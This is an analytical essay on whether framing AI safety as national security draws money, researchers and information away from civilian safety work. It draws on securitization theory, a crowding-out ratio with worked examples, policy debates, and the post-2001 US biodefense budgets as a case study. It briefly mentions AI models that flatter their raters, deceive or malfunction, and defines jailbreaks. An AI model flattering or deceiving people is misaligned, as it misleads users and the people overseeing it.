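# Does treating AI safety as national security crowd out civilian safety work?

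## What security framing is and how crowding out can be measured

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Universities, charities and AI companies did most of the early work. Governments have since become more involved, and they increasingly treat the subject as a matter of national security. This security label could plausibly take money, people and open information away from civilian safety work, or bring more in. People disagree about which it does because nobody can observe how much civilian work there would have been without it.

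The change is easiest to see in names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June of that year the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defense think tank RUSI, treats both changes as signs of a "securitisation" of advanced AI. But an institute can change its name without changing its work, and securitisation theory offers a way to examine what else has changed.

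### Securitization

The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1990s. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security* (1998). They treated security as a type of politics that people can apply to almost any issue, whereas traditional security studies dealt with military threats to the state.

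They start from the speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying certain words performs an action. Saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage. Likewise, when a minister declares that something threatens the nation's survival, the declaration can itself place the issue under different rules, whether or not the danger is really that large. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet governments have built surveillance programs and fought wars over terrorism while accepting traffic deaths.

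The theory has four parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, claims that something is under threat. The threatened thing, called the referent object, has a recognized right to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity, an ecosystem or, in some arguments about AI, humanity as a whole. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, it tolerates extraordinary measures that the usual rules would have blocked, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on civil rights.

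In a hypothetical case, a national security adviser tells a legislature that a hostile state could use a stolen AI model to shut down the power grid, and the legislators believe it. The government then classifies test results that a civilian agency would have published, and few people object.

Before that point, AI safety was an ordinary political issue, with a budget line, lobbyists, critics and published reports. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called such issues politicized, as distinct from issues that governments ignore and issues that are handled outside normal politics. Most of the civilian work that a security turn might harm depends on AI safety being politicized in this sense.

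The theory counts the adviser's speech alone as a securitizing move, meaning an attempt at securitization that may fail. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) sets out three conditions that the Copenhagen School thinks help an attempt succeed: the speaker follows the "grammar" of security by talking about survival and urgency, the speaker holds a position of authority, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to believe. Stritzel also complains, with some justification, that in real cases it is often unclear which audience matters and when it has been persuaded.

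That makes it hard to date the start of a security turn. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review attempts to solve the problem in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. One scholar proposed a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but this leaves open how large the change must be. Another separated moral support from formal support, using the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but the vote in Parliament was enough. The second idea is more useful for AI because votes, budgets and classification rules leave records, while opinion is harder to interpret. In a survey of national security professionals, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. However, the theory requires the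 audience to consent to exceptional measures as well as believe in the danger.

Much official language about AI falls somewhere between ordinary politics and full securitization. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They found two kinds of security language. One names an adversary and justifies secrecy or unconstrained action, and the other describes risks and justifies precautions, safety margins and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the second kind, though it also mentioned national security. Two of the texts used neither.

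Security framing, in this wider sense, means describing AI safety mainly as protection of the state against attack, misuse or rivals, whether or not extraordinary measures follow. The policy writer Anton Leicht likewise treats securitization as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end and consumer electronics near the other. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he judged in early 2025 that the United States had barely begun to move along it. That judgment is now dated, because on June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two of its newest models, and the company cut off every customer to comply. Such an order is much closer to an extraordinary measure than renaming an institute is.

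### Wæver's case for normal politics

In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues for several reasons that the usual aim should be to get issues off the security agenda. The word "security" has long been associated with defense and the state, so calling an issue a security matter tends to bring in an enemy, a threat and a state-run response even where these fit badly. The label also suits people in power, because once they declare an issue a matter of survival, they can claim a right to use whatever means they choose, and opponents find it hard to argue back.

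Wæver's main evidence was Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact with Western society as a threat. The Western politicians who pursued détente tried to remove excuses for that response, so that both sides could handle trade, travel and human rights through ordinary bargaining. Wæver summarized the improvement as "less security, more politics."

Wæver then asked whether environmental damage belongs on the security agenda and answered that it probably does not. Polluters seldom intend the harm, so there is no enemy to defeat, and armies and intelligence services have few useful tools against it. Making producers and consumers pay for the damage might do more good. Some AI safety problems are similar. If a model misleads its user because of a flaw in its training, there is no enemy to deter. On migration, Wæver cited Elizabeth Ferris's observation that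 notions of threat were "crowding out" the view of immigration as a humanitarian or economic matter. Ferris was describing a shift in ideas, and whether budgets shift with them has to be checked case by case.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of survival.

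Framing a problem as a security issue can also bring it more resources. Wæver quotes Buzan on security's "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization." Some scholars want governments to securitize climate change for this reason, since they think ordinary politics will never raise enough resources. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction about total resources, but it suggests that any added resources will tend to go to the state's security bodies and to problems that involve an adversary.

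Funding tied to a security threat may also be temporary. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) describes four ways an issue can leave the security agenda. In one, the threat is resolved and the issue returns to open political debate. In another, which Hansen calls replacement, a different threat takes its place. A research field funded because of a threat could lose its budget through replacement while its scientific problems remain unsolved.

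### What counts as civilian safety work

Civilian safety work here means work on AI safety that people do for the public and can normally publish. It has three branches.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, if a model trained on people's ratings of its answers learns to flatter the raters, alignment researchers might study why this happened and look for a training method that prevents it.

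Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. An outside team might give a model a hundred hacking exercises before it is released, then publish the success rate and the method so that others can repeat the test.

Trust and safety deals with harm to users and the public, including abuse, fraud, deception, discrimination and risks to children. A typical project would measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice to accounts belonging to 13-year-olds and test which filters reduce it.

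"Civilian" describes the purpose and openness of the work, not who pays for it. A defense ministry can fund alignment research that anyone may read, and a science ministry can keep its test results secret. Openness also leaves room for criticism of the security agencies themselves, which would be awkward to write for a classified program. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the public proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, includes concerns about the oversight of commercial models in national security use and about the personal information that can end up in surveillance and targeting systems.

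### Money, people and information

Security work can displace civilian work through three channels.

The most familiar form of crowding out involves money. A ministry may pay for a new security program with funds that would otherwise have gone to open research grants. A private charity may also stop funding model testing once it believes that the government is handling it.

The second channel is competition for researchers. Few researchers know how to test the most capable models, and training more takes years. Suppose a civilian program has $20 million, enough for 100 researchers at $200,000 each. If a security agency starts hiring and the going rate rises to $250,000, the program can afford only 80. Security rules also shrink the pool directly, because they often exclude foreigners. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

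Loss of information is the hardest channel to see in a budget, because a researcher may keep a salary and job title but lose access to the models, test results or criteria the work requires. The White House's executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see before release. RUSI objects that outsiders cannot inspect the criteria, and contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, where the power to demand access rests on a published law. Leicht expects secrecy to also weaken outside experts in arguments, since officials can always reply that the experts have not seen what the systems can do.

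Security framing can also support civilian safety work through all three channels. A security agency might pay for open research, train people who later move to universities, or release data that no civilian body could have gathered.

### A measure for the money

Economists have long used "crowding out" for cases where government borrowing displaces private investment. The same idea gives a simple ratio for safety spending:

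k = (C0 − C) / ΔS

Here C is what civilian safety work receives in a given period, C0 is what it would have received without the security framing, and ΔS is the security spending that the framing added. The numerator is the civilian loss, and dividing it by ΔS gives the loss per added dollar of security spending.

If k = 1, each added security dollar costs civilian work a dollar, and total safety spending does not grow. If k = 0, civilian work gets what it would have got anyway. Values between 0 and 1 mean partial crowding out. A value below 0 means crowding in, where civilian work gets more than it otherwise would have. k can exceed 1 if, for instance, a security program absorbs public grants and also drives away private donors. Total spending changes by (1 − k) × ΔS.

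Suppose a country spent $100 million on civilian AI safety last year. Its civilian budget had been growing by 10 percent a year, so without the security turn it would probably have spent $110 million this year (C0). Instead, the government raised security spending on AI from $20 million to $60 million (ΔS = $40 million), and civilian work received $98 million. Then k = (110 − 98) / 40 = 0.3. Each added security dollar cost civilian work 30 cents, and total spending was $28 million higher than the expected total without the security turn.

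Comparing this year only with last year would give a fall of $2 million and k = 0.05. That comparison misses most of the loss, which is growth that never happened. If civilian work had received $118 million, k would have been (110 − 118) / 40 = −0.2, meaning civilian work gained 20 cents per security dollar.

The ratio covers only the first channel. In the salary example above, civilian spending did not change, so k would be 0 despite the loss of 20 researchers. It is often worth running the same calculation with numbers of researchers instead of dollars. Information has no comparable unit, so the best available evidence is a more piecemeal record of which reports an institute stopped publishing and which outsiders lost access to models.

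### Three ways to get the wrong answer

Relabeling can distort k because a ministry can move existing work under a security heading without changing its content. Suppose that in the invented country, $15 million of the $98 million goes to projects that the ministry now lists under "AI security," with the same staff, questions and published papers. Recorded civilian spending is then $83 million and recorded added security spending is $55 million, so k appears to be 27 / 55, or about 0.49, when the true figure is still 0.3. With no new money at all, the same relabeling would give 15 / 15 = 1, which indicates complete crowding out even though nobody's work was affected. If the ministry instead labels $15 million of new security work as civilian, k appears to be (110 − 113) / 25 = −0.12, an apparent gain in civilian spending.

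There are good reasons to expect relabeling in AI. Leicht describes organizations that repackage their existing concerns to suit a policy shift they see coming, and jokes about the rush to rename the safety institute. The terms also lack settled meanings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the field's tasks building enough common ground between the different communities that discuss "AI security." In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a practitioner who had used the term for weaknesses inside the models, such as their tendency to drift over time, finds the large AI companies using it mainly for theft and misuse by outsiders. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found that the word most closely associated with "safety" in official AI texts was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States, and "stability"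 in China, where a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Anyone computing k therefore has to sort projects by what the researchers do and whether they can publish it, rather than by label.

Suppose now that one agency funds both kinds of work from a fixed $130 million, with $20 million for security and $110 million for civilian work. If security rises to $60 million, civilian work has to fall to $70 million, and k is 1. This is partly just arithmetic. Spending the extra $40 million on a supercomputer would have displaced just as much civilian work, so we learn little from the result about security framing in particular. The total may also depend on the framing. If the finance ministry would have cut the agency's budget to $100 million without the security argument, and security had stayed at $20 million, civilian work would have received only $80 million. C0 is then 80, and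 k falls to (80 − 70) / 40 = 0.25.

**An unrelated cut.** In the first example, civilian work received $98 million against an expected $110 million. If the government had already decided to cut the program by $12 million to reduce its deficit, civilian work would have received $98 million whatever happened to security, so C0 is $98 million and k is 0. But governments rarely label their cuts so clearly, and an official who wants to trim civilian research may find it easier once there is a security program to point to. It helps to check whether the decision came before the security turn, and whether fields with no security angle took a cut of the same size. An unrelated change can also hide a real loss, for example when private giving booms for other reasons.

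All of these depend on C0, which nobody observes. An analyst can estimate it from the earlier trend, from a similar field that governments left alone, or from a country that did not make the same turn, but the three estimates will often disagree. An error in C0 matters more when the security program is small. In the invented country, a 5 percent error in C0 is $5.5 million. With $40 million of added security spending, that error moves k by about 0.14, which is tolerable. With only $5 million, it moves k by 1.1, enough to make no effect look like complete crowding out.

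## The arguments about AI: who expects a loss and who expects a gain

Most people who take a side on crowding out rely on an argument about how governments behave. Among those who expect a loss, some fear for cooperation between countries, some for safety standards, and some for whole topics such as bias. Evidence against one of these fears may not count against the others.

### Racing and secrecy

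In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI would far surpass human abilities within years. He called this "a matter of national security" and wrote that the United States must win. He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced systems in an effort he named the Project, and he dismissed the idea of pausing AI development in a single phrase. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about a danger that AI itself poses to everyone.

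Critics have used the work of Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, to argue against the essay. Sears asked why states so often fail to act on dangers that threaten all of humanity. In the abstract of his dissertation, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he attributes this failure to a contest between two ways of talking about security. In his account, rival powers can agree on restraint when the aim is to protect humanity, but when the aim is to protect the nation, each comes to fear its rival more than the shared danger. Sears studied the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014.

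Those who expect a loss argue that a government that presents AI as a threat to the nation will judge itself by its lead over rivals. It will then resist anything that slows its own companies or shows rivals how those companies' systems work. But evaluators need time to test a model before its release, which delays companies, and alignment researchers need published results, which rivals can read. Civilian safety work would therefore suffer even if its grants continued.

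The atomic case fits this well. Many of the scientists who wanted international control lost their influence once the national security establishment took over the question. The Manhattan Project also continued after the German bomb program had failed, although it had begun out of fear of a German bomb.

Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives a country time for safety work. With a lead of one or two years, it could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical moment, which a lead of one or two months would not allow. This argument deserves weight, since a close race is probably worse for safety than one with a clear leader. But the leader would have to choose to slow down after years of treating its lead as a matter of survival.

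Sears's theory also has a problem with cause and effect. He thinks the outcome depends partly on how stable the balance of power is, so existing rivalry may produce both the national framing and the failure to cooperate. Even so, Washington and Moscow agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in the middle of the Cold War. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that the national and human framings can operate side by side. The human framing is not obviously harmless either, and Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether it would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

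The argument would be much weaker if a government that treated AI as a security matter still delayed its own companies' releases for the sake of alignment, or published test methods that a rival could use.

### Standards and regulation

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) worry more about how safe a system has to be before anyone uses it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered formal risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and society decides how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

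Nobody has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organizations have set their own, looser standards instead, and use the race with China to justify them. They call this "safety revisionism" because it keeps the terms of safety engineering but weakens their meanings. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a defined setting. Under the strictest of four standard levels, a safety system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. AI companies have offered safety cases claiming, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or attaching a number to the claim.

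The last step of the argument is that when armed forces adopt AI on the basis of general capability tests, they set a precedent for civilian uses in policing, energy and border control. This step has the least support. Khlaaf and Myers West say only that it may happen, and they cite a presentation on NATO's use of civil standards. Its title suggests the opposite influence, of civilian practice on the military.

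They also deny that alignment research and capability tests amount to safety in the engineering sense, so more money for alignment would not reassure them. The ratio k could show crowding in even while the standards that systems must meet fell.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 practitioners and found that they preferred caution to speed, which is some evidence that security officials do not want looser standards. The respondents would not give priority to developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they agreed that the government lacks its own independent capacity to test AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. More importantly, the survey measures opinions, and according to the report's own foreword, these have not been enough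 to change the institutions involved. Better evidence against Khlaaf and Myers West would be a defense ministry that required a measured failure rate for each use of a model, followed by civilian regulators who copied the rule.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, makes a related argument about legislation. Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation considerably, and the extra speed adds more to security than the rules would have. Abiri disputes all three conditions. One reason to doubt that a lead would last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months.

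Companies have used national security as an argument against regulation. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, though it never became law. Abiri finds a milder version in China, where the 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content rules.

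But companies would probably have lobbied against regulation even if they couldn't point to China, and an administration keen on deregulation had commercial reasons to listen. Abiri shows that people made the security argument, but showing that it changed the result is much harder. Abiri also wants stronger regulation for national security reasons, citing biological weapons and information warfare, so Abiri's objection is to the race rather than the security label. The American turn to security has since brought some very heavy intervention, including the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, although that order didn't create a published safety standard. A binding safety law that passed mainly because its supporters called it a security measure would be clearer evidence against the view that security arguments weaken regulation.

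### Malfunction and bias

Wæver's point that the word "security" tends to bring in an enemy has a direct parallel in arguments about AI. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) in the week that Britain renamed its institute. The piece distinguishes attacks from faults, and argues that a government body that deals only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks or fraud, will miss a model that malfunctions while helping to run a power grid. It compares this to ignoring an airplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is.

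Work on bias in automated decisions is also likely to suffer, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month. Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue. But he also suggested that little would be lost, calling earlier efforts "largely ineffective anyway." Another expert said that British work on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse appeared to be continuing.

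A better reply than Sestito's is that misuse and malfunction are hard to separate in practice. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) is an attack, but it works because of a weakness in the model. Armed forces also have little use for a system that behaves unpredictably. If AI safety is treated as national security, I therefore expect research on malfunction to keep more support than research on bias, which has fewer obvious uses for a defense ministry.

 

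But bias was already a partisan issue in the United States, and an administration hostile to research on it might have cut that research whatever it was called.

RUSI warns that within security work too, attention to the most capable models may draw effort away from basic protections, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

The renamed institutes' project lists can settle much of this disagreement. If the institutes keep publishing research on models that deceive or fail with no attacker involved, the Center for AI Policy's main fear was misplaced, even if they do less work on bias.

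### The case for a gain

Advocates of the security framing make a political argument for it. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, written shortly before President Biden left office, predicted that national security interests, closely followed by economic ones, would dominate any American regulation of AI for the next four years. It told safety groups to expect changes in their strategy and framing. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes conversations in which lawmakers were receptive to a public-private AI safety effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, focused on fundamental research. A commenter on one of Leicht's posts went further and argued that safety is about the harm we might do to others, security is about the harm others might do to us, and only security will get states to cooperate.

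These texts rely on three premises. The first is that governments will spend money on threats to survival that they would not spend on consumer protection. The second is that an administration that refuses to regulate AI as a commercial product may still pay to make it reliable as a strategic asset. The third is that the research needed to make AI reliable is much the same whoever funds it.

The first premise is consistent with Buzan and Wæver's account of the mobilizing power of security. The second is plausible, and Leicht gives a similar account of why safety advocates adopted security language. The third is weak because a security agency may choose different projects or forbid publication. For example, the Hoover Institution published a call for a national security agenda on AI that goes well beyond evaluating private products and also examines what America's enemies could do with the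 most advanced systems. A government could spend a great deal on that agenda without changing the amount of open alignment research, which would make k zero.

Access to models raises the same difficulty. The US government has arranged to see some models before anyone else, but RUSI points out that independent evaluators still have no shared definition of adequate access. Some evaluators have begun to orient their work toward national security bodies, which may get them better access but could also limit what they publish.

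Leicht objects that advocates need a real answer when a politician asks how AI security differs from AI safety, and that "security sounds great to Republicans" is not one. Persuading a lawmaker also falls well short of securing an appropriation. To show a gain, advocates need to point to a budget for publishable research that exists because of a security argument. If security spending on AI grows for several years and no such budget appears, the promised gain was not real.

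### Were governments securitizing AI at all?

In March 2025 Leicht questioned the debate's assumption that governments were treating AI as a national security matter. Defense contracts for AI were tiny compared with the Pentagon's budget, and he saw no sign that the military was recruiting leading researchers or building up computing power on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. China's government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Leicht also saw obstacles to a shift toward national security, since private investors were already paying for progress and Trump's allies in the technology industry opposed both state control and more federal spending.

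Leicht suspected that confident predictions of securitization could help bring it about, because organizations repackaged their concerns to suit the policy they expected. Established AI companies stood to gain protection from new competitors, defense firms stood to gain contracts, and safety advocates stood to gain a hearing from Republicans. He thought securitization would be very hard to undo once information was secret and agencies had budgets to defend.

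Official language offers one way to check the doubt. Guo and Zhang collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and mapped which terms occur near each other. They moved a 15-word window through the texts and scored each pair of terms, x and y, with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

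P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms occur together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they always occur together. Guo and Zhang also counted how many other terms each term was linked to.

The best-connected term was "high risk" in the European texts, "risk" in the American ones and *anquan* in the Chinese ones. By a second measure, which gives more weight to links with influential terms, the most central terms concerned certification procedures in Europe, fields such as education and employment in the United States, and the labeling of AI-generated content in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things, which are a product to certify in Europe, a system to optimize in the United States, and infrastructure to keep stable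 in China. If so, a loss of "safety work" would also mean something different in each place.

The American results give Leicht some support. The study lists 49 prominent terms from the US texts, including "privacy," "discrimination" and "employment" but not "national security." However, the American sample contains only 26 uses of "safety." Its strongest association, between "safety" and "robustness," appears to rest on a single use of "robustness," because the word appears in only 15 windows, the number that one use produces. The choice of texts also matters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and "security" was their most frequent theme, with 1,367 occurrences against 457 for "regulation."

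The June 2026 order was one of the events that made Leicht's doubt outdated, at least in the United States. Another was the Pentagon's earlier decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Washington had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to CEPA's *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*. By mid-2026, Leicht's *The Flood* described American policy as "a licensing regime by executive fiat," draconian at times and lax once politicians stopped caring.

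Some of the obstacles he named remained, though. The government had not taken over the AI companies or paid for a new Manhattan Project. It gave orders to companies that private investors still funded. Such orders add almost nothing to security spending, so the ratio k does not capture any access that outside researchers lost in June.

It is less clear whether predictions helped cause the turn. RUSI traces the June order to a dispute over a possible jailbreak, and the order came three days after one of the models was launched. A government that had never heard a prediction of securitization might have reacted the same way. European officials had access to the same predictions, yet the EU based its power to inspect models on a published law. Internal records would strengthen Leicht's warning if they showed that officials acted because they thought securitization was inevitable, and weaken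 it if they showed that officials were responding to test results and specific incidents. Leicht also claims that securitization is irreversible, but after the G7 summit in June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat.

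## US biodefense research money after the 2001 anthrax attacks

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores in the US, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The Bush administration and Congress responded with a large program of biodefense research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, directed nearly all of its share through one of its institutes, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID's biodefense budget rose from $42 million in fiscal 2001 to about $1.66 billion in fiscal 2005. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that AIDS research took more than 20 years to reach a comparable sum.

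This episode is one of the best tests of crowding out because the same institute, NIAID, paid for both biodefense and ordinary infectious disease research and kept separate accounts of the two. The figures below come from its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), which NIAID wrote in reply to scientists who had accused NIH of neglecting research outside biodefense.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense ($ million) | NIAID non-biodefense ($ million) | All NIH non-biodefense ($ million) | NIAID biodefense grants | NIAID non-biodefense grants |
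|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 20,460 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 22,802 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 26,243 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 | 887 | 3,280 |

The grants are research project grants, the usual awards to scientists at universities and hospitals. The 2005 counts are estimates. The 2003 biodefense figure excludes $371 million for buildings, which would bring the total to the $1.5 billion that officials usually quoted.

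### The microbiologists' letter

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized an open letter to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, which the journal *Science* published on March 4, 2005. In it, 758 microbiologists described "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research." According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, the signers had received NIH grants or sat on the committees that award them in bacteriology and mycology, the study of fungi.

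Ebright compared NIH's grant records for fiscal 1996–2000 with those from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, rose from 33 to 497. Grants for model microorganisms, the well-understood species that biologists use to study how microbes work in general, fell from 490 to 289, or 41 percent. Grants for disease-causing microbes outside the biodefense program fell from 627 to 457, or 27 percent.

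Carol Gross, a signer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), studied how *E. coli* regulates itself. She had kept her own grants but told UCSF (2005) that many excellent scientists had not kept theirs, and that young people were finding it very hard to enter the field.

The signers also thought that the government had misjudged the danger. Bonnie Bassler of Princeton pointed out that anthrax had killed five people, while malaria, cholera and other infections kill millions every year. *Lung Infection* similarly compares the $287 million that NIH spent on lung infections in 2004 with $1.63 billion for biodefense. This argument about priorities could be right even if biodefense had taken no money from other research. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) recounts that a *Washington Post* editorial responded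 to the letter by criticizing the microbiologists for failing to grasp what security officials believed about al Qaeda. This exchange fits Wæver's warning that opponents find it hard to argue with a security claim, although the signers did get a meeting with Zerhouni.

NIAID criticized the data on three grounds. One was that Ebright's first period ran for 60 months and his second for only 52. This objection was fair, but the difference is easy to correct for. If grants had continued at the same monthly rate for another eight months, the count for model microorganisms would have reached about 333 and the count for other disease-causing microbes about 527. This reduces the falls to 32 and 16 percent. The correction is rough, because NIH does not award grants evenly through the year, but more than half of each fall remains.

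The database was also poorly suited to the task. It held abstracts of funded projects but no dollar amounts, and a search for a microbe's name also returned grants that mentioned the microbe only in passing. NIAID noted that "plague" appeared in more abstracts than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. These passing mentions probably inflated the apparent increase in biodefense grants, but they do less to explain a fall in the other two categories.

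The most serious objection was that the signers had counted grants from only four NIH review panels (called study sections), two for bacteriology and mycology and two for microbial physiology and genetics. NIAID said that 21 panels had reviewed the bacterial physiology grants it awarded in 2000, and 30 had done so in 2004. The signers' count could therefore fall because work had moved to other panels. NIAID's chart, which included all the panels, showed bacterial physiology awards rising, with a marked increase when the biodefense money arrived in 2003. That timing suggests that many of the additional awards were biodefense grants, which was roughly the signers' complaint.

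As a remedy, the signers wanted NIH to merge the panels for bioweapons agents with those for basic microbiology. NIAID replied that NIH's central review office had no separate biodefense panels and ranked all applications together. But NIAID itself ran special panels for biodefense programs it had initiated, with money set aside for them. It defended this by saying that the money never competed with other funds, though the signers presumably wanted it to compete. NIAID's description of the central office was also incomplete at best, because slides that NIH (2005) prepared for a May 2005 meeting with microbiologists list "Bacterial Biodefense Agents" among the review groups set up in the fall of fiscal 2005.

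### Was the money new?

NIAID's main defense was that Congress had added the biodefense money to the institute's budget without taking any from other research. NIAID's table supports this. From 2001 to 2005, the institute's non-biodefense budget grew by 32 percent, while non-biodefense funding across NIH grew by 31 percent.

These figures allow an estimate of k, the civilian loss per added dollar of security spending. Suppose that without the biodefense program, NIAID's other research would have grown at the NIH-wide rate. It would then have received $2,611 million in 2005 (C0). It actually received $2,646 million, and biodefense spending had risen by $1,616 million since 2001:

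k = (2,611 − 2,646) / 1,616 = −0.02

That is too close to zero for the sign to matter. Excluding NIAID's own budget from the NIH total gives the same answer, and starting from 2000 instead of 2001 gives −0.01. Only the first year, 2002, looks different. NIAID's non-biodefense budget grew by 7.7 percent that year, compared with 11.4 percent across NIH, which makes k about 0.5. But biodefense had grown by only $145 million by then, too little for a reliable estimate, and the gap had closed by 2003.

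The two budgets were less clearly divided in practice. Before 2003, NIAID paid for much of its anthrax and plague research out of general microbiology funds. It then moved this work to the biodefense budget and used the general funds for other microbes. Biodefense money also supported research on salmonella, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which kill people every year through natural infection. NIAID reported that from 2000 to 2004 its spending on salmonella research rose by 270 percent and its spending on shigella, a cause of dysentery, rose by 560 percent. It said biodefense money accounted for much of the increase in such areas. NIAID published only percentages, so the increases may have been small in dollars. If a tenth of the 2005 biodefense budget went to research that should count as civilian, k falls to about −0.14, which indicates modest crowding in.

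All these estimates assume that biodefense spending did not affect the rest of NIH, and there is good reason to doubt that. In 1997 both parties had agreed to double the NIH budget by 2003. Agres reports in *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget* that President Bush requested an increase of $3.7 billion for the last year of the doubling, including about $1.5 billion for bioterrorism research and infrastructure. Treatment Action Group, an AIDS advocacy organization, complained in *To Double or Not to Double* that the "lion's share" of the new spending was for bioterrorism, though the share was about 40 percent. Congress settled on $27.16 billion, and advocates declared the doubling complete, Agres reports in *Final 2003 funding*. Without the biodefense money, the NIH budget would have been about $25 billion, well short of the target.

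The answer depends on what Congress would have done without the anthrax attacks. If it would have completed the doubling anyway, ordinary medical research lost $1.5 billion in 2003 and k for NIH as a whole was 1. If it would have stopped at $25 billion, k was 0. Comparing NIAID with the other institutes can't show which is true, because a loss spread evenly across NIH would have slowed growth at all of them. NIAID received about a tenth of non-biodefense funding, so its share of a $1.5 billion loss would have been only about $150 million. Its non-biodefense research could have looked well protected while cancer and heart research lost most of the money.

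Some displacement is likely, because legislators had made a public, bipartisan promise and had already kept it for four years. Complete displacement is less plausible. Treatment Action Group noted that many people had wondered whether the new administration would keep to the schedule at all, and the bioterrorism money may have made the target easier to meet.

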